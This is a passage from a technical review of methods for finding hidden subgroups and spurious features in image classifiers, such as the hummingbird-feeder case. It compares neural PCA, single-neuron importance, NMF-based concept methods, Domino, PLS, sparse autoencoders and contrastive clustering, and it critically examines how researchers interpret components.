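Step 1 can drop rare subgroups, which tend to end up in late components. The procedure also favours subgroups that raise the logit, because the labellers see the training images with the largest α. Hummingbirds in an unusual setting that lowers the logit would be at the other end of a component, where nobody looks.

For "hummingbird", component 2 corresponds to the feeder. The conference version of the study reports α values for this component between −1.0 and 2.2 for five random training images of the class, and between 5.6 and 7.5 for the four highest-scoring images. Neuhaus and colleagues also show ten photographs of feeders without a hummingbird, with α between 2.9 and 5.9 and a "hummingbird" probability of 0.78 to 0.94. They chose these ten because four different classifiers all labelled them "hummingbird", so the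 examples show that the error can happen but not how often.

The feeder also affects component 3, which the researchers associate with images that show only part of a feeder. A single kind of object can therefore be spread over several components, so a component is not the same as a subgroup.

### Directions or single neurons

Before NPCA, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for spurious features in single neurons. They also used a robust ResNet50. For each class, they averaged each neuron's activation over the training images that the network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight for the class. They called the result the neuron's importance and examined the five most important neurons for each class.

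An earlier method picked the neurons that best predicted the classifier's errors. Singla and Feizi point out that this fails when a classifier gets every image right by relying on a spurious feature. Neither their method nor NPCA depends on errors.

Singla and Feizi's single-neuron method measures a neuron's importance by its entry in the class average, which NPCA calls ψ̄. They average over the images predicted as the class, while NPCA averages over the images labelled as it, but Neuhaus and colleagues report that this difference does not change the top five neurons. The single-neuron method ranks neurons by this average, whereas NPCA subtracts it and ranks directions by the variance that remains.

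In the two-neuron example, the bird neuron has an importance of 4 and the feeder neuron 2, so the bird ranks first. NPCA ranks the feeder first and gives the bird no variance. If a feature occurs in a share p of the images and adds d to one entry of ψ each time, it adds pd to the average and p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For a given d, a feature in every image therefore adds the most to the average and nothing to the variance. With feeders in 15% of the images, the feeder neuron's importance would fall to 0.6, while the bird neuron's would stay at 4.

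This probably explains why the single-neuron method missed the hummingbird feeder. In a real network, many neurons can respond to a hummingbird's plumage, bill or outline. These neurons are active on most images in the class, so they can easily fill the top five places. The method doesn't require the five neurons to differ from one another, so their highest-scoring images may show the same kind of photograph. Consistent with this explanation, Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the neurons ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, and concluded that a thorough search might need more than five neurons per class.

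The search might also have missed the feeder because the network didn't use it. To rule this out, Neuhaus and colleagues ran NPCA on the network of Singla and Feizi. The top five components for "hummingbird" showed clearly different groups of images, while the top five neurons showed similar groups and no feeder. This network also relied on feeders when the researchers tested it on photographs without hummingbirds, so the search had missed a feature that the network was using.

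They then compared NPCA with the single-neuron method on all 1,000 classes of the same network. For each of a class's top five components and top five neurons, they took the five training images with the highest values and counted how often the same image appeared for two components or for two neurons. A class can have at most 50 duplicates. The single-neuron method had 24 to 28 duplicates in its three worst classes, "badger", "king snake" and "groom". For "badger", three of the neurons had the same five images. NPCA's worst class, "lumbermill", had 10 duplicates.

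Four of the five neurons for "groom" showed nearly the same kind of image, but human judges marked three as spurious and one as genuine. Three of the NPCA components for "groom" showed separate spurious features: the bride, the ceiling and its lights, and trees or bushes. For "king snake", one component showed the hands holding the snake, which none of the top five neurons showed.

NPCA has fewer duplicates because its components are at right angles, so no two can point in nearly the same direction. Two components can still have the same top-scoring images, because one photograph can score high on several components. Four of the "lumbermill" components formed two such pairs, all showing tree trunks or planks. Two components for "English foxhound" both showed a white fence. The neurons for that class had no duplicates, but none of them showed the fence.

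The count of duplicates measures only how varied the images are, not whether the groups are real subgroups. Random directions might also produce few duplicates. Neuhaus and colleagues also measured the visual distance between the images in three ways, and the distances were larger for NPCA in all three. They warn that these measures were built to detect copies or small changes to an image, so larger distances may mean little.

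Single neurons can still be useful. Augustin and colleagues edited test images to strengthen or weaken neurons that Singla and Feizi had marked as spurious. For "fiddler crab", strengthening one neuron added sand to the background and weakening it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. The sand and a similar feature for "prairie chicken", dry grass, therefore both look harmful, although the single-neuron method does not test whether features are harmful.

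### Why the totals are not comparable

Singla and Feizi first examined 232 classes and found 160 spurious class-neuron pairs. Singla and colleagues later extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, bringing the total to 630. NPCA found about half as many spurious features, but the two studies counted different things.

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examined per class | 5 neurons | 10 components, chosen from 128 |
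| Target | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
| Who decided | Majority of five crowd workers | Two labellers who had to agree |
| Spurious features found | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The difference in what each study counted as spurious probably matters most. The crowd workers marked a neuron as spurious if it responded to a separate object or the background. For NPCA, the visualization also had to show mainly the spurious feature, and the ten components had already passed a test for high class probability. A background that makes the classifier only a little more confident could therefore count in the crowd-worker study but not in the NPCA one.

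The total of 630 also includes repeats. Each class-neuron pair counts separately, so the three "groom" neurons marked as spurious add three to the total even though they show nearly the same thing. NPCA can also count a feature twice, though this seems less common. The two studies also used different robust networks. The reported number of classes for NPCA differs between versions of the paper, with the conference version giving 230 for the same 322 features.

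Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set around spurious features in 100 classes, and the single-neuron method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of those classes. This comparison may be biased towards NPCA, because they chose the 100 features from their own findings and the set could not include anything that only the single-neuron method had found. They acknowledge this, which is why they also ran both methods on the same network.

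## What changes when the activations are split in another way?

NPCA's components are always at right angles, and an image can have a negative amount of any of them. PCA imposes both properties, whatever the photographs show. But a feeder is either in a picture or not, and the direction for feeders need not be perpendicular to the one for flowers. Other decompositions drop these constraints, and some also use the classifier's predictions or images of other classes to determine where to split.

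### Parts that can only add

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) needs activations that are never negative. Many networks provide these, because they replace negative numbers with zero. Write the activations of one class as a matrix A, with a row for each of its n images and a column for each of p neurons. NMF looks for two smaller matrices U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

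which is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each of the r columns of W is a part, meaning a list of p activations. Row i of U gives the amount of each part in image i. Someone has to choose r in advance, and this matters more than in PCA. The first five principal components stay the same whether one keeps five or fifty, but asking NMF for a sixth part can change the other five.

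NMF uses no negative numbers, so one part cannot remove what another adds. PCA, by contrast, can describe a hummingbird at a flower as the class average minus some of the feeder component. If an NMF part contained both the bird's bill and a feeder, it would add feeder activations to every picture with a bill. The error is therefore usually smaller when each part contains only things that occur together.

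This tendency does not guarantee a unique answer. Take the two-neuron example again, with activations (2, 0) for a bird without a feeder and (2, 4) for a bird at a feeder. Two parts are enough to reproduce both images exactly, in at least two ways:

| Parts | Amounts in (2, 0) | Amounts in (2, 4) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 4) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | "Bird" plus "feeder" |
| (2, 0) and (2, 4) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | "Bird alone" or "bird with feeder" |

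In the first row, the parts are objects, and a photograph can contain both, whereas in the second row they are kinds of photograph, and the amounts work like cluster labels. The split is also exact if the second part is (t, 4) for any t between 0 and 2, because (2, 4) = (t, 4) + (1 − t/2) · (2, 0). PCA has only one answer here because, after it subtracts the average, (2, 2), all the variation is along the feeder neuron.

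The choice also changes how the logit splits. With class weights of 2 and 1 and no bias, the bird at the feeder has a logit of 8. Under the first reading, 4 comes from the bird and 4 from the feeder. Under the second, all 8 comes from "bird with feeder", and the feeder makes no separate contribution.

An empty feeder, (0, 4), would distinguish between the two pairs of parts. The first pair reproduces it exactly. The closest the second pair can get is 0.8 times (2, 4), or (1.6, 3.2), which includes most of a bird and has a logit of 6.4 instead of 4. But correctly labelled photographs of hummingbirds never show a feeder without a bird, so the class's images are not enough to rule out the second pair.

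### From parts of images to groups of images

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) proposed ICE as an alternative to ACE, an earlier method that clusters the activations of image segments. They compared several matrix factorizations in computational tests and in experiments with people. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) produced the parts that people could best make sense of. It also had the highest fidelity, meaning that a model built from its parts most closely matched the original network.

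ICE works on one class at a time. According to *FICNN* (2023), a survey of such methods, ICE factorizes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which hold separate activations for each position in the image. Each part therefore gets a map showing where it occurs, and the average of that map is the part's score for the image. One drawback, noted in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), is that ICE predicts with a linear classifier that only approximates the original network.

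*CRAFT* (2022) cuts random crops from the images, computes the network's activations for each crop, and applies NMF to those activations. To split a part it has already found, it can repeat the factorization in an earlier layer on images that contain that part. Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which includes CRAFT, describes this kind of extraction as dictionary learning, where the dictionary is a set of directions and every activation is a combination of them. Clustering also fits this description if each image may use only one direction.

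Both methods look for "concepts", and a concept need not define a subgroup, since it may occur in every image of the class. NMF also does not subtract the class average, so its largest parts may well be what all the images share. To find subgroups, someone has to look for parts that are strong in some images of the class and weak or absent in others.

### Tying the parts to the predictions

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, object that ICE and CRAFT try only to reproduce the activations. If the reconstruction is off by δ, the logits are off by δ multiplied by the classifier's weights. A small error can therefore matter a great deal if it falls on neurons with large weights. (NPCA multiplies activations by their weights for much the same reason.)

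They tested this on images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly. They replaced each image's activations with their reconstruction and had the network's last layer classify the result. For the class "train" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, only 40% of the predictions stayed correct with CRAFT's reconstructions. For "English springer", a dog breed in ImageNet, the predicted label stayed the same with both older methods, but the probabilities changed considerably.

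Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to the NMF objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the classifier computes from the original activations, and q is the list it computes from the reconstruction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

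Bhusal and colleagues extracted 25 parts per class from ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four attributes in the CelebA face dataset. The table gives the reconstruction error followed by the KL divergence, both for ResNet-34. Lower values are better for both.

| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.497 / 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.462 / 0.458 |
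| CelebA | 0.148 / 0.212 | 0.498 / 0.110 | 0.375 / 0.021 |

ICE reproduced the activations best every time, and FACE came closest to the original predictions. FACE's lead over CRAFT on ImageNet was small here but larger with a second network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400).

The study also proves that the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL). FACE's KL on ImageNet is 0.220, so the total difference is at most about 0.66, where the largest possible is 2. On CelebA the bound is much tighter, at about 0.2.

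In another test, Bhusal and colleagues removed the most important parts first and measured how fast accuracy fell. They ranked the parts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each part accounts for. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. A higher score means a faster fall. On ImageNet and COCO, a penalty weight λ of 0.00001 already helped, but values of 1,000 or more made the scores drop sharply.

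The penalty does not resolve the ambiguity in the two-neuron example. Both factorizations reproduce the activations exactly, so both have a KL divergence of zero whatever λ is, and FACE could return either "feeder" or "bird with feeder". This makes some of its results hard to interpret. For the CelebA class "gray hair", the top part was hair in CRAFT, the forehead in ICE and facial features in FACE. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features, but a good match between predictions does not show that FACE found the right parts, because different sets of parts can lead to nearly the same predictions. They also did not test whether people understand FACE's parts, and the method is currently suitable only for convolutional networks.

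### Clustering with the predictions included

*Domino* (2022) presents a clustering method that uses the classifier's predictions, which NMF on its own does not. The method describes each image by its true label, the classifier's prediction and an embedding (a list of numbers from a separate network). It assumes that each hidden subgroup has its own cluster of embeddings, mix of labels and mix of predictions.

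Bissoto and colleagues used a version without the true labels, so that it also works on new, unlabelled images. Their embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on images together with text, and PCA reduces them to fewer dimensions. The clustering then maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the relative size of subgroup j. The second factor measures how well the embedding zᵢ of image i fits the subgroup's Gaussian distribution, and the third measures how well the prediction ŷᵢ fits the predictions in that subgroup. The exponent γ controls how much weight the predictions get.

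Suppose two subgroups have the same size and fit an image's embedding equally well. The classifier labels 90% of the first subgroup and 60% of the second "hummingbird", and it also labels this image "hummingbird". With γ = 1, the image is 1.5 times as likely to belong to the first subgroup as to the second. With γ = 10, it is about 58 times as likely.

Bissoto and colleagues used 15 subgroups throughout. As they raised γ, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups grew. At first the subgroups stayed about as uniform in their known attributes as before, but uniformity eventually dropped. The researchers stopped raising γ just before that drop, at 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions.

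To test the method on known subgroups, two artificial marks were added to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared more often on images with an enlarged heart, so the classifier could learn to rely on it. Without labels for either mark, the clustering found subgroups whose accuracy gaps matched the true ones. An analysis based on the lines alone missed the much larger gaps due to the tag. On real X-rays, CLIP did about as well as a version trained on biomedical images.

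Among real skin lesions, the classifier was only 5% accurate on one subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign ones malignant. That is a serious failure, though a high γ makes such a group likely. The subgroups closely matched recorded features such as the lesion's colour and area, which is better evidence that the lesions in each subgroup share something visible.

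Domino's advantage depends on the kind of subgroup. In the original study, Domino did clearly better than earlier methods on rare subgroups. When a subgroup came from a strong correlation between the class and some other property, a plain table of true against predicted labels sometimes did better than Domino.

### Directions that follow the classifier's record

Domino puts images into clusters. Partial least squares (PLS) instead finds directions, as PCA does, but specifically those that vary together with a second set of measurements. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses PLS in a method called DIM.

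DIM also starts from CLIP embeddings instead of the classifier's own activations. For each image of one class, it takes the embedding x and a list z with the classifier's record on that image. The record contains the loss, the logit and whether the prediction was correct, after each pass through the training data. DIM then proceeds as follows:

1. Find a direction w for the embeddings and a direction h for the records, both of length 1, such that the scores u = wᵀx and v = hᵀz have the largest possible covariance.
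2. Use linear regression to predict the embeddings from u and the records from v, and subtract these predictions.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left, until there are n directions.

Suppose the embeddings of four images are (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first number is brightness and the second distinguishes whales from dolphins. The record for each image is a single number, its loss, which is 1 above average for the two whales and 1 below average for the two dolphins. PCA puts brightness first because its variance is 100, while the second number's variance is 1. But brightness has zero covariance with the loss, so PLS picks the direction that separates whales from dolphins.

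PLS could still rank brightness above the whale direction if brightness were even weakly correlated with the loss. At a correlation of 0.2, its covariance with the loss would be 2, compared with 1 for the whale direction. PLS therefore reduces PCA's bias toward high-variance directions but does not eliminate it.

To identify weak subgroups, DIM computes the n scores for each image in a separate validation set and uses the direction on which the image scores highest as its pseudo-label. The classifier's accuracy on the images with each pseudo-label then shows which subgroups it classifies worst. One weakness is that the pseudo-labels depend on which end of a direction gets the high scores. Step 1 does not determine this, because reversing both w and h leaves their covariance unchanged.

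Like NPCA, DIM uses the classifier to choose directions, but it relies on the classifier's results on the images rather than its weights. DIM's directions lie in CLIP's space, so they do not split the logit, and DIM has no equivalent of α. But researchers can compare the directions directly with text to help name them. DIM can also use differences between images that the classifier gets right. If the classifier labels every hummingbird correctly but gives higher logits to the ones at feeders, PLS can still use the logits to find a feeder direction.

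### How well does PLS recover known subgroups?

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 groups of CIFAR-100 and treated the five original classes in each group as hidden subgroups. The classifier did much worse on some subgroups than others. For "aquatic mammals", its accuracy was 54.6% overall, but only 34% for beavers and 37% for whales. They did the same with a ResNet-34 on 13 BREEDS classes of ten subgroups each.

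DIM was compared with Domino, with a version of DIM that uses PCA instead of PLS, and with a method by Jain and colleagues that finds one direction separating correct from incorrect predictions. The counts in brackets are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-100: match score | CIFAR-100: weak subgroups found | BREEDS: match score | BREEDS: weak subgroups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
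| DIM | 22.97 | 57.5% (23 of 40) | 24.15 | 61.5% (40 of 65) |
| PCA | 10.76 | 52.5% (21 of 40) | 7.56 | 53.8% (35 of 65) |
| Domino | 12.20 | 35.0% (14 of 40) | 10.3 | 38.4% (25 of 65) |
| Jain and colleagues | 3.06 | 45.0% (18 of 40) | 3.45 | 46.1% (30 of 65) |

The match score compares each direction with CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a whale". It uses the absolute cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers pair directions with subgroups to get the largest total, which they report as a percentage. With five subgroups, a score of 22.97 means that the five cosines add up to 0.2297. Their average is about 0.046, which corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees. DIM's scores for two, three, four and five directions were 9.9, 14.9, 19.4 and 22.9, growing steadily as one would expect from a sum.

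DIM's lead on this measure is weak evidence that it recovered the subgroups. Several versions of CLIP use embeddings of 512 numbers. In a space of that size, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.035 with any fixed direction, so five random directions would score about 18 even without choosing the best pairing. DIM is only slightly above that, and PCA and Domino are below it. When Zhang and colleagues guided PLS with the true subgroups instead of the classifier's record, the CIFAR-100 score was 22.03, which was no improvement. Part of the problem may be that the measure compares differences between images with embeddings of text.

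The share of weak subgroups found is easier to interpret. A subgroup counts as weak if the classifier's accuracy on it is below the median for its class. In CIFAR-100, two of the five subgroups in each of the 20 classes are weak, which makes 40 in all, and every percentage in the CIFAR-100 column corresponds to a whole number out of 40. DIM finds two more of them than PCA. Picking two subgroups per class at random would find 16 of the 40 on average, or 40%. In BREEDS, where five of the ten subgroups in each class are weak, picking five at random would find half on average.

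A difference of two subgroups on CIFAR-100 and five on BREEDS is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that such subgroups are impossible to find without information from the classifier. The comparison also provides little evidence about NPCA, because the PCA in this test used CLIP embeddings and had no access to the classifier's weights.

### One set of directions for all classes

The methods described so far usually learn new directions for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically learns one large set of directions from images of all classes, and researchers then look at which ones are active on images of a particular class.

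Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The layer that Sharma chose produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in an image. The SAE treats each position as a separate input x and computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has 8,192 entries, called units, and each unit has its own direction, a column of W₂. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus 0.01 times the average entry of z. The second term pushes most units to zero for any given input. As in NMF, the amounts cannot be negative, but the directions can contain negative numbers, and there are far more directions than neurons.

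Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each unit. For three of eight hand-picked units, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, another to the landing gear strut and nearby areas of the Dash 8, and the third to areas around the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. Other units were less specific. For a unit that responded to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings, only 36% of the patches came from the most common family, the A330. None of the eight responded to only one clearly defined part.

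A shared set of directions can therefore contain some that are specific to one class. But a unit that responds to every 737 does not distinguish between subgroups of 737s. The dataset also labels each aircraft's variant, a finer category than its family. Sharma could have used the variants as hidden subgroups but did not. The test set averaged only about 14 photographs per family, so 50 patches may come from just a few photographs.

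Blurring the area around the patch where a unit activated most strongly changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Setting the unit to zero throughout the image lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average and never changed the prediction. Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many units. If so, a subgroup is more likely to correspond to several units than to one.

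*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a related difficulty. Shin and Kim trained SAEs with 6,144 units on the penultimate activations of ImageNet classifiers, allowing at most 32 active units per image. They measured the overlap between two images as the number of units active in both divided by the number active in either. In a vision transformer, the overlap for two images of the same class was about 0.09. If both images use all 32 units, they share only about five, though this is still far more than the 0.17 units that two random sets of 32 would share on average.

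The overlap would be evidence of subgroups only if it were higher within a subgroup than between subgroups. A low overlap across the class is not enough, because it would also occur if every image had its own mix of units. Shin and Kim did not compare overlap within and between subgroups, because their aim was to detect images from classes the network had never seen.

Comparing images of one class required using the same directions for every image, so they took the 16 units with the highest average activation in each class. This would work poorly for finding hidden subgroups, because a feeder unit could easily fall outside the top 16, much as the feeder was not among Singla and Feizi's top five neurons.

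Shin and Kim also tried PCA on each class in place of the SAE, and measured how well each version separated familiar classes from similar unfamiliar ones. PCA had a slightly higher AUC on two transformers (81.64% against 81.23%, and 81.42% against 80.90%) and a lower one on a ResNet-50 (76.69% against 78.22%). Across seven networks, the SAE was at most 0.93 points behind the best choice of directions, and PCA at most 1.91. Shin and Kim suggest that PCA's results suffer because it estimates each class's directions from that class's images alone. The same problem may affect NPCA, but the test did not involve subgroups.

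### Using other classes to decide what matters

Some of the variation within a class also occurs in every other class. *Automatic Discovery of Disease Subgroups by Contrasting with Healthy Controls* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the handwritten digit 7. Some people draw a bar through the middle of their sevens, but the most obvious difference between sevens is stroke thickness. Deep Cluster, which alternates between clustering images and training a network to predict the clusters, separated thick sevens from thin ones. Its balanced accuracy in separating barred sevens from unbarred ones was 0.540, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

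Their own method, Deep UCSL, treats the sevens as patients and all other digits as healthy controls. Stroke thickness also varies among the controls, so it should not define a subgroup of sevens. The middle bar is specific to sevens. For an image x with label y (seven or not) and an unknown subgroup c, the method maximises

Σₖ Q(c = k) log p(y | x, c = k) − KL(Q(c) ‖ p(c | x))

Q contains provisional subgroup probabilities. Training alternates between two steps:

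1. Keep the network fixed and run a form of k-means on the activations of the sevens. This gives each seven its probabilities Q. Every other digit gets the same probability, 1/K, for each of the K subgroups.
2. Keep Q fixed and train the network. The first term trains a separate classifier to distinguish each subgroup of sevens from the other digits. The second trains the network to predict Q from the image.

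Deep UCSL works mainly because of the equal probabilities. The network must give every example of the other digits, thick or thin, the same prediction, 1/K, which discourages it from using thickness to sort the sevens. Deep UCSL reached a balanced accuracy of 0.920 on 400 sevens that the researchers had labelled by hand.

They then applied the method to medical images with known subgroups. The table also includes results for an ordinary classifier trained only to separate patients from controls, whose activations were clustered afterwards with k-means.

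| Images | Subgroups | Guessing | Ordinary classifier | Deep Cluster | Deep UCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens | With or without a bar | 0.50 | 0.633 | 0.540 | 0.920 |
| Brain scans | Two psychiatric disorders | 0.50 | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Chest X-rays | Bacterial or viral pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.560 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Retinal scans | Three conditions | 0.33 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.626 |
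| Other eye images | Five conditions | 0.20 | 0.424 | 0.533 | 0.560 |

Deep UCSL beat Deep Cluster every time, but by at most about seven percentage points on medical images, compared with 38 on the sevens. In the pneumonia images, for instance, the difference between the two diseases was apparently large enough to find without controls. The digit example seems to have been chosen because it shows the problem so clearly.

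The ordinary classifier did poorly on most of these tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that training on class labels can pull similar subgroups together. Deep UCSL avoids the problem by training a new network, so its results do not show which subgroups an existing classifier separates or treats differently.

NPCA's class weights partly substitute for the controls, because they should shrink the variation in stroke thickness if thickness does not help distinguish sevens from other digits.

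Contrasting a class with other classes could also hide a spurious feature. For example, chest drains also appear in some X-rays without pneumothorax, so a method that ignores features that vary among these controls might ignore the drains. That would be reasonable when looking for subtypes of a disease, but it would miss the subgroup behind the classifier's failures.

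## How do researchers work out what a component stands for?

Neuhaus and colleagues interpret component 2 of the "hummingbird" class as standing for bird feeders. The component is an unlabeled list of 2,048 numbers, so they inferred its meaning from photographs, a generated image and heat maps, each of which can be misleading.

### The highest-scoring images

The simplest approach is to sort a class's training images by α, the component's contribution to the logit, and look at the top images. Neuhaus and colleagues used the top five. If all five show a feeder, the component probably has something to do with feeders.

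But the top five images are a small and unusual sample. Roughly 200 hummingbird photographs clearly show a feeder, so these five would be only the most extreme 2.5%. If large feeders raise α more than small ones, the top five would all be close-ups, and the subgroup would seem narrower than it is. Researchers would have to sample images from the whole range of α to see what a typical member looks like.

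Photographs that share one property usually share others too. Augustin and colleagues point out that natural images often contain several objects, so it is unclear which of them activates a neuron. Suppose half the photographs in a subgroup have a blurred background, and the blur has no effect on α. There is then a 1 in 32 chance that all five top images have a blurred background. With 32 such irrelevant properties, on average one will appear in all five images by chance.

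The top images also give no information about the negative end of the component. A negative α can mean more than the absence of a feeder, since Augustin and colleagues note that negative values may correspond to a different feature.

### Generating one image for each kind of photograph

Feature visualization generates a new image that strongly activates a neuron. It starts from some image, computes how the activation would change with the colour of each pixel, changes the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats this many times. Nguyen and colleagues write the goal as

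x* = argmaxₓ (Φ(x) − R(x))

where Φ(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much. Without R, the result is usually unrecognisable, because countless meaningless images also produce a high activation.

A single image is not enough for a class with several kinds of photographs. The "bell pepper" neuron responds to both red and green peppers, and a single visualization tends to mix their colours and parts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore generate a separate image for each kind:

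1. Collect the penultimate activations of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class. In their network, each image has 4,096 of them.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with PCA and then to two with t-SNE.
3. Sort the images into ten clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 images nearest to its centre.
5. Start the optimization from this average image instead of a random one.

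For "grocery store", this produced separate images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. For "bow tie", one image showed a cat wearing a bow tie.

The differences between these images come largely from the starting points, because step 5 maximizes the same class neuron every time. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which different random starting images usually led to the same final image. The ten visualizations therefore illustrate the ten clusters, but they are weak evidence that the network distinguishes ten kinds of grocery store. K-means would return ten clusters even if there were only three kinds.

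The network can assign a visualization to another class. It labelled two of the "grocery store" visualizations "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. This makes some sense because some training photographs of grocery stores show little except produce.

### Starting from a grey image

The visualization for class-wise neural PCA maximises the α of one component instead of the activation of the class neuron. It also starts from an image without any content:

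z = g + argmax α(g + δ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30

Here g is a plain grey image with every colour value at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the change to it. The L2 distance ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The algorithm takes 200 steps and keeps this distance within the limit. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a distance of 30 lets each value change by about 0.08 if the change is spread evenly. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the limit small because earlier visualizations of single neurons had produced exaggerated patterns.

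The starting image is grey and contains no objects, so any object in the final image must come from the network. For component 2 of "hummingbird", the grey image turned into a feeder without a bird. Singla and Feizi started from training images instead, which makes it hard to tell whether the network produced a feature or only strengthened one that was already there.

This works only if the network is adversarially robust. A classifier is robust at an image x, for a limit ε, if x + δ gets the same label as x for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Ordinary classifiers are not robust. Someone who can compute their gradients can usually find a change too small for people to notice that leads to a wrong label. Adversarial training counters this by searching for the most harmful change to each training image and then teaching the network to label the changed image correctly:

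min_θ Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The network's weights are θ, and L is the loss for image xᵢ with label yᵢ.

Visualizing a component and attacking a network both involve searching for pixel changes that increase a number. In an ordinary network, the easiest way to increase α is to add noise that means nothing to people. Adversarial training makes the network much less sensitive to such noise, so a large increase in α requires visible shapes and colours.

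But a robust network may use different features from an ordinary one. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust vision transformer recognised with high confidence but an ordinary one did not. The objects kept their shapes, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like. The robust network apparently relies more on shape and less on texture. If an ordinary classifier recognised a subgroup by its texture, the robust network's visualisations might not show that texture.

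The component's name is also open to question, because the hummingbird image contains features of red flowers. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched a large photo collection for images with a high α on this component, many results showed red flowers and no hummingbird. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the component may respond to red, flower-like shapes in general.

### Heat maps

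GradCAM marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a score. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each neuron has a small map with one activation per position in the image. GradCAM weights each map by how strongly it affects the score, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero.

The score is usually a class logit, but Neuhaus and colleagues use α. In a ResNet50, φⱼ is the average of Aⱼ over all positions. For component l, the heat at position p is therefore proportional to

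max(0, ⟨1, vₗ⟩ Σⱼ vₗⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ(p))

Without the maximum, the average of this expression over all positions would equal α plus a constant. The heat map therefore shows where the positive contributions to α come from and leaves out anything in the image that lowers α.

The map also shows only a location, so a bright area over a feeder could mean "feeder", "red" or "flower-like", which are the readings researchers need to tell apart. Each position in the last layer depends on a large part of the image, so objects next to the bright area may have contributed. Neuhaus and colleagues mention that earlier tests of such methods for finding spurious features had mixed results, though the maps tend to be better for robust networks.

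### The labelling protocol

Neuhaus and colleagues combined the three kinds of evidence on one screen for each component. The top row showed the generated image and the five training images with the highest α, along with the class probability and α of each. The row below contained the six heat maps. The labeller, a machine learning researcher, then chose "spurious" or "not spurious". A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

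- The generated image mainly shows an object that does not belong to the class.
- All five training images show this object.
- The heat maps are brightest outside the class object.

Each condition covers a weakness of the others. Five photographs of hummingbirds at feeders could be a coincidence, but a feeder is unlikely to appear by chance in an image generated from plain grey. The photographs help when the generated image is difficult to recognise.

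Labelling one class took about 45 seconds, or 4.5 seconds for each of its ten components, and all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. The labeller marked 337 components as spurious. A second labeller checked these and rejected 15, which left 322.

The second labeller agreed with the first on more than 95% of the marked components, which suggests that the decisions were not just one person's impressions. But the second labeller did not check the components that the first had passed over, so the agreement could have been just as high if the first had missed half of the spurious features. The 322 is therefore better read as a count of fairly clear cases than as an estimate of how many spurious features there are.

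Both labellers also judged the same five photographs for each component, so if those were unrepresentative, both could easily make the same mistake. They had only two choices on the screen, so they could agree that a component was spurious even if one thought it showed feeders and the other red flowers. More labellers would reduce individual errors, but they would not reveal this kind of disagreement unless each independently wrote down what the component showed.

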